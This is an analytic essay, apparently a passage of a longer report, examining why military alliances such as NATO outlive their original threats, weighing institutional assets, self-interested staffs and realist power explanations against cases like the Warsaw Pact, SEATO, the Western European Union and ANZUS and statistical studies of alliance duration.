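The officials agreed less on whether NATO was consciously repeating what it had done with West Germany. Some said the German case was an explicit model for admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Others saw no real parallel, because West Germany had been a defeated and occupied country whose neighbours feared it. The evidence linking NATO's growth to its old methods of managing mistrust is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reused its planning staff and procedures.

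### How strong the evidence is

Wallander calls NATO a preliminary test and says that a single case cannot show why some institutions adapt and others do not. She also chose an alliance that everyone knew had survived. To show that general assets made the difference, she would need to compare NATO with alliances that lacked such assets and ended, and to check that no alliance with them had also ended. She would have little other research to draw on. Duffield, in *International Security Institutions*, observes that scholars have written very little about security institutions as such and lists Wallander's work among a few theoretical exceptions.

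The fifteen officials she interviewed were also an unusually sympathetic group. All were American, and several had helped to design or run the programmes they described. Every official she asked strongly disagreed with the suggestion that Partnership for Peace might have grown simply because the partners wanted it. Their answers are useful evidence, but people who have spent years building on an organisation's procedures are likely to think those procedures important. French or Polish officials might have given a different account. One of the Americans conceded that the US Air Force had accounted for 85 per cent of the Kosovo operation, which suggests that American aircraft mattered more in that case than the alliance's procedures.

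The argument is also hard to test because general assets are easiest to recognise after they have proved useful. An aircraft carrier is obviously more mobile than a base, but it is much harder to predict whether a planning staff that has spent forty years preparing for a Soviet invasion will be any good at peacekeeping. If NATO had failed in Bosnia, a critic could have pointed to those forty years and called the staff a specific asset. A fairer test would ask people who did not know the outcomes to sort several alliances' assets, as they stood before the threat disappeared, into general and specific.

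The timing also fits the theory poorly. Wallander reports that officials attributed NATO's survival in the early 1990s to inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear, with American leadership at the centre. Adaptation became important only from about 1993, so the alliance survived its first few years without an enemy largely unadapted. She listed findings that would count against her model, but none covers an alliance that survives at first without adapting much.

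Institutional assets may still have mattered during those years in the way Keohane describes. One official said they had tried to build on existing institutions because these, such as the integrated command, had taken a long time to create. On this reasoning, the time needed to replace the command would justify keeping it for a while, even if nobody yet knew what to do with it.

Wallander does not deny that American power was necessary. She replies that it cannot explain the wider pattern, because the European Union also grew stronger in the 1990s even though the United States was at best indifferent to it. This example shows that institutions can develop without American backing, but not that NATO could have done so.

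The threat was also not entirely gone. NATO kept its pledge of mutual defence, which is as specific to threats as anything it has, and Wallander says that American officials were unwilling to accept even a small chance of Russia becoming dangerous again. NATO could have dropped most of its Soviet-specific forces and still survived partly because of this fear. An article that NATO published in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues that no other organisation could have reinforced the alliance's eastern members as it did. The allies may therefore have kept NATO in the 1990s partly as insurance, and not only because it was useful in places like Bosnia.

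Cause and effect may even be reversed, with allies building and maintaining shared assets because they already want the alliance to last. Jae Jeok Park argues that an alliance can outlast its threat if its members value it as insurance for the international order they prefer and also invest in arrangements that protect the alliance itself. On this view, shared assets would be a sign of commitment as well as a source of it.

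### How later work has used and revised the theory

The 2022 NATO article still uses Wallander's vocabulary, crediting the alliance's longevity partly to its "portable institutional assets". It notes that Wallander had by then become an assistant secretary of defence in the Biden administration. It gives equal weight to the political bargain between America and Europe, and adds that taking on a new task does not guarantee success, as Afghanistan showed. *NATO's Dilemma* (Shabab 2010) applies the same theory to that war. It credits general assets such as the North Atlantic Council with helping 28 members work together. But each country paid for its own contingent, which encouraged some to leave the expense to others, so Shabab proposes a central budget. Procedures that get allies into a mission may therefore not be enough to run it well.

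Jae-Jung Suh seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Wallander. He argues that the alliance between the United States and South Korea has lasted because its assets are *specific*, according to the Wilson Center's *Power, Interest, and Identity in Military Alliances* (2008), a summary of a public discussion of his book. The two countries have invested in weapons systems that work together, common operating procedures, language training, and shared bases and command posts. These would lose value outside the alliance, and South Korea would have to pay for expensive replacements to defend itself without them. Suh adds that such investments create groups of officers and officials with an interest in keeping the alliance.

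Wallander and Suh can both be right, because an asset may be specific to a *partner* or to an *enemy*. A South Korean officer who has spent years learning American procedures would lose much of the benefit if the country changed allies, but could still use that knowledge if the two allies turned together to a different problem. NATO's strategy of flexible response lost most of its value when the enemy disappeared, even though the members kept the same partners. Partner-specific assets give allies a reason to stay together as long as they still want some kind of joint defence, though such assets may also let one ally exploit the other's dependence. NATO's integrated command was useful against many enemies but worked only for a particular group of partners, and that combination probably helps an alliance survive more than either feature alone.

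However, South Korea's alliance had an enemy throughout, so its survival cannot show that partner-specific assets would hold allies together without one. The historian Gregg Brazinsky pointed out in the discussion that North Korea refused nuclear inspections and sent agents into the South.

In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) adopt Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets. They suggest that members can find new uses for general assets but may write off specific ones as sunk costs. They list assets as one of four reasons for survival, along with high replacement costs, officials' efforts to adapt an organisation, and officials' efforts to defend it. Of 534 organisations founded since 1815, they count 153 as major because they had a wide membership, strong institutions or at least fifty staff. Ten per cent of the major organisations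 had died, compared with 33 per cent of the minor ones.

The gap suggests that organisations with more assets last longer, but it is weak evidence about which kind of asset helps. States may also give large staffs and strong rules to the organisations they already value most. In an earlier study of 150 organisations, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020), Debre and Dijkstra found that secretariat size was the only significant predictor of death. That result suggests that an organisation's staff may explain its survival at least as well as the usefulness of what it owns.

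Large assets have not always been enough to keep an organization alive, either. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and its members closed it a few years later because they thought the need for it was passing. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that the members treated its assets as sunk costs. Yet its successor, the UN refugee agency, was soon doing some of the same practical work.

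*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports that, of 26 major organisations that had ended, 21 passed on some of their functions or assets to another body. The Warsaw Pact was one of the five that passed nothing on. When the Western European Union, a defence pact among European states, ended, the European Union took over its satellite centre and research institute but left most of the rest.

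The Western European Union closed, but its satellite centre was useful enough to survive. A general asset, one that suits many purposes, may also suit many owners, so an alliance's members can transfer it and close the organisation. NATO's integrated command was harder to move. In the 1990s no other European body had a comparable headquarters, and the command depended on American officers and forces that would not have moved with it to a purely European organisation. General assets are therefore more likely to preserve an alliance when its members cannot easily divide or transfer them.

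## The argument that staffs and officials keep alliances going

In Wallander's account, NATO's planning staff was one of the general assets that helped the alliance survive. The people on such a staff may also want the alliance to continue for reasons of their own. If they can influence governments' decisions, the alliance may outlast its members' need for it.

### How a staff can prolong an alliance

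The simplest motive is employment. The mechanic who looks after the five farms' harvester will lose work if they sell it, so he has a reason to suggest using it for another crop. International officials may have more to lose. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who expected them to fight for their generous pensions. The argument applies only where people's livelihoods depend on the organisation, which may not be true of an AI coalition. Within NATO, it applies less to the many headquarters officers who are on loan from national forces and go home after a few years.

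Officials can also influence decisions because they draft the papers that ministers rely on. If an alliance's enemy collapses and ministers ask what to do next, the staff might offer them the present force, a smaller force, or a smaller force that also does peacekeeping. All of these options keep the alliance. A minister who would rather close it needs a plan from people at home, who know less about the alliance's budgets and contracts. Debre and Dijkstra note that large secretariats can build up expertise that governments find hard to match. Delay also helps the staff, since an alliance with no expiry date continues until someone acts to end it.

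According to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018), the political scientist Robert McCalla argued that staff generally will not accept that they are obsolete, so when their original task is finished they keep finding new ones to justify the organisation's existence. After the Cold War, the American senator Richard Lugar said that NATO should go "out-of-area or out-of-business", meaning that it had to act beyond its members' territory. Dijkstra and Debre report that the United States pursued this aim together with NATO officials.

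An alliance's staff usually have supporters outside its organisation. A defence ministry has a department that deals with the alliance, and generals may owe their promotion to a good posting at its headquarters. Arms manufacturers benefit when allies buy compatible equipment. In the late 1990s the president of the US Committee to Expand NATO was also an executive at Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft that new members might buy. The dissertation *When NATO adapts* describes how former NATO leaders use old relationships to help solve the alliance's problems long after leaving office. Such people can lobby a parliament or write to a newspaper more freely than serving officials can. However, a general may defend NATO because it makes the national army more effective, so these groups' support is not always evidence of self-interest.

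### How much officials mattered to NATO

In *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, McCalla (1996) accepts that the people in an organisation try hard to keep it going. But he argues that NATO survives only as long as its members want it to, and he gives more weight to institutionalist theory. On that view, NATO is part of a broad relationship in which the same governments deal with one another on many issues and at several levels, so leaving the alliance could disrupt much more than a country's defence plans.

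McCalla is right that the members have the final say. They pay the staff, and the North Atlantic Treaty allows any of them to leave with a year's notice. But members' wishes may depend partly on what officials tell them. If a minister votes to keep the alliance because every option the staff wrote assumed it would continue, both the minister's wish and the staff's drafting help explain the result. To show that the staff made the difference, a historian would need to find governments that changed their minds because of what officials did.

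In a report for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Seth Johnston, an American army officer and scholar, makes the bolder claim that NATO's own bureaucratic actors played "pivotal, yet overlooked" roles in its adaptation. *How NATO adapts* (Johnston 2017) studies "critical junctures", periods when the alliance's strategy and organisation were open to major change. They include the dispute over West German rearmament between 1950 and 1955 and the debate that led to flexible response in the 1960s.

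In 1995 NATO's secretary-general, Willy Claes, allowed air strikes in Bosnia to go ahead when member governments acting together might have delayed them. In July Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the United Nations had declared a safe area. The allies then agreed to answer attacks on other safe areas with air strikes. On 28 August a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo killed dozens of people. NATO decides by consensus, so a new Council meeting would have given any hesitant government a chance to ask for more time. Claes did not call one and treated the Council's approval from earlier that summer as sufficient. The bombing began on 30 August.

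The decision mattered to NATO's future because another failure in Bosnia would have made the alliance harder to justify. But Claes was using authority that the governments had given him a few weeks earlier. The United States wanted the strikes and supplied most of the aircraft, and the UN's commanders also had to agree. Claes could make it harder for reluctant members to delay, but he could not have ordered the bombing if they had refused to approve it.

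The episode therefore supports the claim that officials can affect how and when an alliance acts. It is weaker evidence that they kept NATO going, since no major member was trying to disband it. *When NATO adapts* also gives officials an important role, but finds that the alliance can change only in limited periods during and after a crisis. Officials may have a good plan ready for years before governments are willing to consider it.

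### How often organisations with staffs survive

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studies 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, most of them not alliances. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted no more than twenty.

These figures count against the idea that officials can usually save their organisation. The study counted only bodies with a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so all 218 that ended had at least the beginnings of a staff. But 101 of them merged with another body or had a legal successor, and some of their officials may have moved to the new body. Only 110, about a fifth of all the organisations studied, ended because members dissolved them, stopped using them or let their treaties expire.

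Security organisations were especially likely to end in one of these ways, with a risk about 1.8 times that of economic organisations after allowing for differences such as region and number of members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks the likely reason is that political upheavals remove the need for a security organisation, whereas governments that close a technical body usually still want somebody to do its work. If so, an alliance's staff have a harder job than most, because they have to find the organisation a new purpose as well as defend it.

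The best evidence that staff help is Debre and Dijkstra's finding that organisations with larger secretariats were less likely to die. Of the 150 organisations they studied, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new body and 9 had become part of an existing one. They estimated the effect of secretariat size on the hazard, the chance that an organisation which has lasted until a given year will die in that year. In their main model for the years since 1945, the hazard for organisations with more than fifty staff was about a ninth of that for smaller ones. Over the whole period since 1815, it was just under a quarter. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the later period runs from about a fiftieth to three-fifths.

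Only four of the large organisations had ended. One was COMECON, the economic organisation of the Soviet bloc, which had about 2,000 staff but still ended in 1991 along with the bloc. It is probably the closest of the four to an alliance that has lost its purpose.

The coding may also exaggerate how much a large staff protects an organisation. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some short-lived organisations may therefore count as small only because they left few records.

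Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. Officials may fight for their jobs, but they may also help members reach agreements they would otherwise miss, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open which of these matters. If a staff keeps an alliance going by being useful, that is Wallander's argument about assets. The argument from self-interest adds to it only if officials can preserve an alliance that its members no longer find useful.

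Gray (2018) provides some evidence on this in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, although it concerns trade organisations. She studied 70 international organisations from 1948 to 2013, all of which aimed to create free trade among their members. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their economies, distances and languages would predict. A "zombie" kept operating, but its members traded less than that. A dead organisation was inactive or had disappeared from the standard yearbook. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead.

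Gray expected organisations to do better if they could attract good staff and let them act independently. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult cities. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, is based in Georgetown, Guyana, where crime and poverty have made recruitment harder. In her model, an organisation in a city as unattractive as Georgetown is about as likely to be a zombie as to be alive. Organisations in more attractive cities, and those whose officials had more authority in practice, were more likely to be alive.

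If skilled officials mainly used their talents to keep useless organisations open, zombie organisations would tend to have good staffs. Gray finds that they are less likely to. Her measure of staff quality is indirect, however, and cities with high hardship pay tend to be in countries where trade faces other obstacles, which her controls for wealth and region may not fully account for. Her test would also be hard to repeat for alliances. Low trade suggests that a trade organisation is failing, but an alliance that deters its enemy may produce very little visible evidence that it is working.

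### Survival on paper and as a working alliance

An alliance survives on paper if its treaty remains in force and its headquarters is still staffed. It still works as an alliance if its members plan and train together and expect one another to fight. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, and even specialists disagree about individual cases. Gray counted the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, as alive in 2013 because it had started to meet again. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its plenary has not met since 2007, although its secretariat still exists.

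In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) proposes tracking an organisation's meetings and output separately and comparing each with its past level. If members keep meeting but produce less and less, the organisation is probably stagnating. Gray cautions that this is not always a failure, because a dormant organisation can preserve legal authority and experience at low cost until members need it again. In an earlier article, she suggests that organisations designed to lie dormant are more common in security than in economics. Her example is the Caribbean's Regional Security System, founded in 1982, which has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada except join occasional military exercises.

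The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation was revived after a quiet period. The United States created it in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Western Europe. When the aid ran out, the members kept meeting but achieved much less, and their talks on a European free trade area failed. Because the organisation still existed, they had somewhere to negotiate its future, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A staff can keep such a forum open, but here the governments had to agree on what to do with it.

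Gray (2026) also separates organisations that lack capable staff from those whose members do not want them to act. More money and better officials may fix the first problem but not the second, which is more serious for an alliance. A headquarters can update war plans and organise exercises, so that members can revive the alliance more quickly and cheaply if a threat returns. But it cannot supply the troops or make a government willing to risk them. NATO's 2022 article treats the members' integrated militaries and habits of consultation as just as important as the alliance's bureaucracy and command structures, and those militaries belong to the member governments.

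Lobbying can sometimes replace a lost member's money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other states to increase their pledges. NATO's staff could try the same if a large member stopped paying its share of the headquarters budget, which is small compared with what the allies spend on their own forces. If that member also withdrew its army, the staff would have to persuade other governments to build new forces, which might take years.

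A vested staff can therefore do much more to keep an alliance formally in existence than to keep it working. Keeping an office open costs little, and a government that wants to close it has to spend time persuading the others. Even so, officials can fail to keep an organization open when powerful states want a new start. During the Second World War the remaining officials of the League of Nations tried to keep part of it alive in Geneva, and in 1944 they drafted a report to improve its reputation. The Soviet Union, which the League had expelled in 1939, was openly hostile to it, and the United States had never joined. When governments met in San Francisco in 1945 to found the United Nations, the League's representatives at first had no assigned seats. The League closed the following year, and about 200 of its officials went to work for its successor.

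## The reply that interests and power decide, tested on alliances that ended

The League's officials could not save their organisation in 1945 because the strongest states wanted a new one. Realists think any institution, including an alliance, lasts as long as it suits its most powerful members, and that its headquarters and staff make little difference. If they are right, NATO's assets were a by-product of American policy and would not have kept the alliance going without that policy.

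### NATO as an instrument of American policy

Waltz, who had predicted NATO's decline, defended the realist view in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He accepts that large organisations are hard to get rid of. NATO's headquarters had 2,640 officials in 1993, and he presumes that most of them wanted to keep their jobs. But he argues that NATO is first of all a treaty between states, and that the states decide what happens to it. Waltz thinks it survived because the United States wanted to keep its hold on the foreign and military policies of European governments. The American official John Kornblum called the alliance "a vehicle for the application of American power and vision" in Europe.

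Waltz has some direct evidence of what Washington wanted. In 1991 France and Germany hoped to revive the Western European Union as the defence arm of the European Union they were negotiating. Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, wrote to warn NATO's European members against forming independent positions on defence. In December the Western European Union's members agreed to strengthen it as NATO's "European pillar" as well as the EU's defence component, and President George Bush said he was pleased.

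He also doubts that NATO's procedures constrained its members much. In early July 1990 the alliance announced that it would draw up new plans for its forces. By the end of the month, the main European members had announced large cuts without waiting for those plans.

Waltz then compares NATO with the alliances before the First World War. The Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) and the Triple Entente (France, Russia and Britain) had hardly any institutions, but they were quite durable because each side saw a pressing threat in the other. Governments of the time knew how to set up a bureaucracy, and Waltz thinks they built so little together because the allies were of similar strength and were still competing with one another. NATO and the Warsaw Pact each had a single dominant member that could organise the others and hardly needed any one of them. When France left NATO's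 command in 1966, for example, American officials did not say they would have to spend more on defence.

On this account, a dominant member both sets up the headquarters and holds the alliance together, so the link institutionalists see between shared assets and lasting alliances would appear even if the assets had no effect. Foresight could produce the same link. Governments that expect to need each other for decades have reason to pay for a joint command, just as couples who expect to stay together are more likely to buy a house. The house may make separation harder, but the fact that homeowners stay together longer does not prove it.

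Waltz had expected NATO to dwindle and disappear, and he attributes his mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly". He says that international pressures push states in a direction without determining what they do, and that a state as strong as the United States can ignore them with little to fear in the short run. That may be true, but it would let a realist explain NATO's collapse by the missing threat and its survival by American wishes. Wallander objected that Keohane's argument could fit any outcome, and the same objection applies here unless there is separate evidence of what the strong state wanted, such as Bartholomew's letter.

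American interests and NATO's assets are also hard to separate. Keohane and Lisa Martin asked why major states would spend money on institutions that did not matter. Waltz answered that states do this to serve what they believe to be their interests. But an existing alliance with an American commander and forty years of practice would serve those interests more cheaply than a new one, so the United States may have wanted to keep NATO partly because of these assets.

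### The European Union and the OSCE

The growth of the European Union in the 1990s, Wallander's counter-example to the argument from American power, supports Waltz about as well as it supports Wallander. The EU grew mainly in fields such as trade and currency. It achieved little in defence for most of the decade, and the letter of 1991 shows that the United States cared a good deal about what it did there.

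Another comparison is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which included the United States, Russia and nearly every European state and specialised in consultation, mediation and monitoring. By Wallander and Keohane's reasoning, it was well suited to managing risks because the countries most likely to cause trouble were already inside it. In the mid-1990s Russia wanted to make it Europe's main security organisation, but the United States preferred NATO, and NATO got the leading military role in Bosnia.

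A realist would say that the stronger state got its way. An institutionalist would say that the OSCE had no military headquarters and could not have run a force of tens of thousands of soldiers. Both are true, so the comparison does not settle which explanation is right.

American support has not always been enough, either. The plan for a common European army failed in 1954 although the United States backed it. A dominant state's wishes matter a great deal, but other governments sometimes refuse to go along, and Waltz's argument is less useful for explaining when they can.

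### Institutions as one cause among several

Walt, also a realist, gives institutions a larger role. He expects alliances to last longer when one member is much stronger than the rest, when the members share political values and when the alliance is highly institutionalised. He adds that a state with many allies may keep a commitment of little value for the sake of its reputation, because abandoning it would worry its other allies.

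A dominant member can hold an alliance together by contributing more than its share, rewarding loyal allies or punishing disloyal ones. The Soviet Union overthrew the governments of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it feared losing them as allies. Walt adds that this works only while the leader is much stronger than its allies and still cares enough to make the effort, and that the effort gradually weakens it.

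Walt's case for institutions is close to Keohane's and Wallander's. He adds that an alliance's capabilities are most worth keeping when they depend on a division of labour that would be hard to replace. He thinks the 1991 Gulf War could not have been fought without NATO's assets, even though NATO did not fight it.

But he also warns that institutions can hide an alliance's decline. He compares an ageing alliance to Dorian Gray, who stays young in Oscar Wilde's novel while his portrait grows old. Ministers keep meeting and issuing bland statements, so nobody notices how far the members' interests have diverged until one of them needs help.

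Walt's position is more plausible than a single-cause theory but harder to test. NATO had a dominant leader, shared values and strong institutions, so we cannot tell from its survival how much each contributed.

Rafferty (2000), in *Alliances as Institutions*, proposes a more definite model for alliances that already have institutions. It predicts what members will do from how well the alliance performs and how attached they have become to it. If the alliance performs well, they give it new tasks if they are attached to it and otherwise keep it as it is. If it performs badly but they are attached to it, they cut it back and try to save the rest. They dissolve it only when it performs badly and they feel no attachment.

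One useful consequence is that members should usually leave in stages. The difficulty is measuring attachment without looking at whether they left.

### Four alliances that ended or shrank

A better test would compare alliances that had different assets when the threat faded, but whose leading members were equally keen to continue. If assets matter, alliances with more assets, or more adaptable ones, should last longer. If Waltz is right, assets should make no difference once we account for what the strongest member wanted. No historical cases fit this test exactly, but four alliances besides NATO differ enough to be useful.

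| Alliance | Joint assets | Who controlled them | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, 1955–1991 | Joint command, staff and common equipment | The Soviet Union | Communist governments fell, and Moscow did not use force to keep its allies |
| SEATO, 1954–1977 | Secretariat and planning office | The members, by unanimous agreement | Members stopped thinking it useful |
| Western European Union, 1954–2011 | Small staff, satellite centre and research institute | Its European members | The EU took over its tasks |
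| New Zealand's part in ANZUS, 1951–1986 | Joint exercises and shared intelligence, but no headquarters | Each government | A dispute over nuclear-armed ships |

The Warsaw Pact is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that a large joint organisation is enough to keep an alliance together. It had a joint command in Moscow, regular exercises, a committee of defence ministers and largely common equipment. But its commander was always a senior Soviet officer who was also a Soviet deputy defence minister, and in a war the Soviet General Staff would have directed the allied armies. The Soviet Union also had separate treaties with its allies, so it did not depend on the Pact for its position in Eastern Europe.

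After the communist governments fell in 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev hoped to turn the Pact into a more political organisation of equal members, but most of the new governments wanted to leave. They agreed with Moscow to close the military structure by the end of March 1991 and dissolved the Pact on 1 July, almost six months before the Soviet Union broke up.

NATO, the Warsaw Pact's official enemy, still existed, and the balance of forces had moved in its favour. But for Poles, Hungarians and Czechs, the country most likely to invade was their own ally, the Soviet Union. Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains this better than a simple comparison of power does. The case also fits his account of dominant alliance leaders, since the Soviet Union was no longer willing to do what was needed to keep its allies in line.

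Wallander could reply that the Pact lacked the right assets, because its command gave one member control over the rest, whereas NATO's reassured members about one another. That difference is real, and people could see it long before 1989. But the Pact's members also shared equipment and training, and if such assets hold allies together, they had a great deal to lose by leaving. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still had mostly Soviet-designed weapons when they joined NATO in 1999. They accepted years of awkward and expensive conversion to change partners, so partner-specific assets did little to hold allies who feared their partner.

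**SEATO.** The United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines founded the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) after France's defeat in Indochina. It had a secretariat and a military planning office in Bangkok and held exercises, but it had no standing forces or joint command. Its members had to agree unanimously before it could act, and they could not agree when communist forces advanced in Laos in the early 1960s. In 1962 the United States assured Thailand that its promise of help did not depend on the other members' agreement, so Thailand, the member that relied most on SEATO, needed it less.

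Members then left in stages, much as Rafferty's model would predict. France withdrew from military activities in 1967 and stopped paying in 1974. Pakistan left altogether in 1973, after SEATO had done nothing to prevent its defeat by India. After communist forces won in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, the remaining members decided to dissolve SEATO, and it closed in June 1977.

SEATO had few assets, but by 1975 the United States also had little interest in another commitment on the Asian mainland, so both theories predict its end. The threat had not faded either, since the side SEATO was meant to contain had just won.

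Two useful SEATO projects and the treaty itself outlasted the organisation. Its graduate school of engineering in Bangkok became the independent Asian Institute of Technology, and its cholera laboratory in Dhaka became an international research centre. The treaty remains in force, and the United States still treats it as a basis for its commitment to Thailand.

The Western European Union began with the Brussels Treaty of 1948 between Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Duffield notes that the treaty's members at first had a much more elaborate organisation than NATO, with a military command and regional planning groups. But the United States belonged to NATO, and in 1951 the Brussels members handed their military structure over to NATO's new headquarters. If initial assets had decided which organisation lasted, the Brussels command should have survived.

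The pact lasted another sixty years. West Germany and Italy joined in 1954, when it was renamed the Western European Union. It then helped to monitor West German rearmament. Waltz observes that in more than four decades it never found a significant role independent of the United States. The EU took over most of its crisis-management work from 2000. In 2009 the EU's treaties gained a mutual defence promise, and the members closed the Western European Union in 2011.

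This case is the realists' best evidence about cause and effect, because the assets moved to the alliance with the strongest member. It also shows that a defence treaty can last for decades with almost no military organisation of its own, as long as another body does the work and nobody has a pressing reason to end the treaty.

Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed the ANZUS treaty in 1951. They created a council of foreign ministers but no headquarters or permanent staff. In 1985 New Zealand's Labour government refused to admit an American warship without an assurance that it carried no nuclear weapons. The United States, which would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried them, suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986.

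The external threat was much the same as before. Walt attributes the break to domestic politics and to how little protection New Zealand would lose by gaining some independence, since the United States was going to stay in the Pacific anyway.

The alliance between Australia and the United States continued under the treaty. The two countries jointly ran installations such as Pine Gap, a ground station for American intelligence satellites in central Australia, while New Zealand had nothing as important to Washington. Australia and New Zealand had the same treaty and dominant partner and faced similar threats, but the alliance with more shared assets survived.

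That is what institutionalists would expect, but Australia's government had also accepted visits by nuclear-armed ships. The United States built its stations in Australia partly because Australia was well placed and willing to host them. The installations may have strengthened the relationship, but they were also a sign that it was already strong.

Britain and Japan allied in 1902 to resist Russian expansion in East Asia, and Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 removed most of that danger. Chen (2016), in *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, shows that the two governments still renewed and revised the alliance in 1905 and 1911, although they had built no formal institutions. Britain wanted to bring forces home to face Germany, and Japan wanted support for its gains in Korea and Manchuria. The alliance ended in the early 1920s, when their interests in China clashed and the United States pressed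 Britain to give it up.

Chen explains the renewals partly by "alliance-specific assets", which include the overseas territories each side wanted to protect. But Britain and Japan had not built those possessions together. The case is better evidence that new interests can replace an old threat, and that allies can adapt a treaty without a joint staff.

### What larger samples show

Most alliances do not last long. Duffield finds that 263 alliances with a defensive purpose between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average. Purely defensive alliances averaged 15.1 years, and this figure will rise because some were still in force. Alliances with both defensive and offensive purposes averaged 8.2 years. Of 14 purely offensive alliances, only four lasted more than two years.

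Major wars ended many alliances. Only two of the roughly 40 alliances formed before 1870 outlived the wars of German unification. Only two of those that existed before the First World War survived it, and only five of those that existed before the Second survived that war.

Alliances have also become more durable. Those of 1815–1865 lasted 8.7 years on average, and those of 1945–1995 lasted 17.7, with some still running. Joint institutions became more common too. Twenty-one of the 28 founding agreements that provided for an integrated command date from after the Second World War, as do 36 of the 41 that provided for a permanent bureaucracy. Both trends fit the institutionalist argument, but nuclear weapons also date from 1945, and two superpowers worked hard to keep their allies for most of the later period. Either could also explain why alliances lasted longer.

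Studies that allow for such differences have found less support for the institutional explanation. Bennett's *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration* (1997) analysed 207 alliances between 1816 and 1984. It found that alliances became more likely to end as they got older, whereas they should become less likely to end if they gradually turn into institutions.

This counts against the idea that time alone makes an alliance strong, but it gives little evidence about the effect of shared assets, because an alliance's age is a poor measure of them. The Anglo-Japanese alliance was older in 1911 than NATO was in 1952, but NATO already had a headquarters and an international staff.

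Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, use a more direct measure, recording whether and how 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed from 1816 to 1989, ended. In 105 cases a member broke a major promise or pulled out early, which they call violation. Another 75 alliances ended when the members agreed on different obligations, 47 ended after fulfilling their terms, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations.

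The researchers assume that leaders treat the cost of founding an alliance as sunk and compare its future costs and benefits, so they expected alliances to be vulnerable when circumstances changed. The hazard of an early end, by violation or renegotiation, was 88 per cent higher after a significant change in a member's power and 62 per cent higher after the external threat to a member had fallen. The result for threat is less secure because it depends on how large a fall must be before the researchers count it.

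Leeds and Savun also expected allies who had agreed to close military coordination in peacetime to be less likely to break their promises, because what they had built together would be hard to replace. They found instead that a step up their three-level scale of coordination was associated with a 102 per cent higher hazard of violation. They have no clear explanation, but suggest that some ambitious agreements collapse before the allies can carry them out. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya planned to merge their armed forces fully and soon quarrelled over how to do it.

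Other results give both sides of the debate more support. Violation was 62 per cent less likely when the treaty also covered non-military cooperation, which fits Keohane's argument that governments hesitate to cheat a partner with whom they have other business. It was 59 per cent less likely when only one ally was a major power, which fits Waltz's emphasis on dominant members.

The surprising result about coordination is a reason not to assume that institutions always help, but it doesn't show that a working headquarters weakens an alliance. The researchers measured what each treaty provided for, and allies may build much less or much more than that. NATO's members, for example, built most of its institutions after signing the treaty. The study also covers only two-member alliances, so it leaves out NATO, the Warsaw Pact, SEATO, the Western European Union and ANZUS.

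Chen comes closer to testing the effect of physical assets, examining 125 two-member alliances between 1945 and 2001 to see whether, in each year, the allies kept the treaty as it was, revised it or abandoned it. Allies with military installations on a member's territory had an estimated 9.9 per cent chance of revising the treaty in a given year, compared with 2.3 per cent for allies without them. A formal military or political organisation had no clear effect. Chen argues that allies would have much to lose if they gave up the bases, so each side can believe that the other wants a deal.

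However, allies with installations were also more likely to abandon the treaty (3.9 per cent, against 2.0 per cent for those without), although this difference is too uncertain to rely on. When Chen compares revision directly with abandonment, installations make no clear difference to which one the allies choose. Installations may give allies more to renegotiate without making them less likely to abandon the treaty.

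### Cause or symptom

All of these comparisons face the same problem, because governments choose which alliances to invest in. Suppose there are 100 alliances, half of them firm and half doubtful, and a headquarters has no effect on survival. Eight in ten of the firm alliances survive, as do two in ten of the doubtful ones.

If 30 firm alliances and 5 doubtful ones each build a headquarters, 25 of those 35 (71 per cent) will survive, compared with only 38 per cent of the other 65. A researcher who could not tell which alliances were firm would conclude that headquarters nearly double the chance of survival.

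The error can also go the other way, because allies who distrust each other may build more together out of worry. If a headquarters has no effect on survival, but 30 doubtful alliances and 5 firm ones have one, only 29 per cent of the alliances with a headquarters survive, compared with 62 per cent of the rest, and the headquarters looks harmful. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that something like this could explain their result, since leaders may ask for close coordination when they most fear that a partner will break its word.

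Unequal power could also explain why institutions and durability sometimes go together, even if neither causes the other. Turney (2017) argues that alliances between a strong state and a weak one build institutions more often and more deeply, because the strong state gains influence and the weak one gains protection. Leeds and Savun found that such alliances are less likely to be violated.

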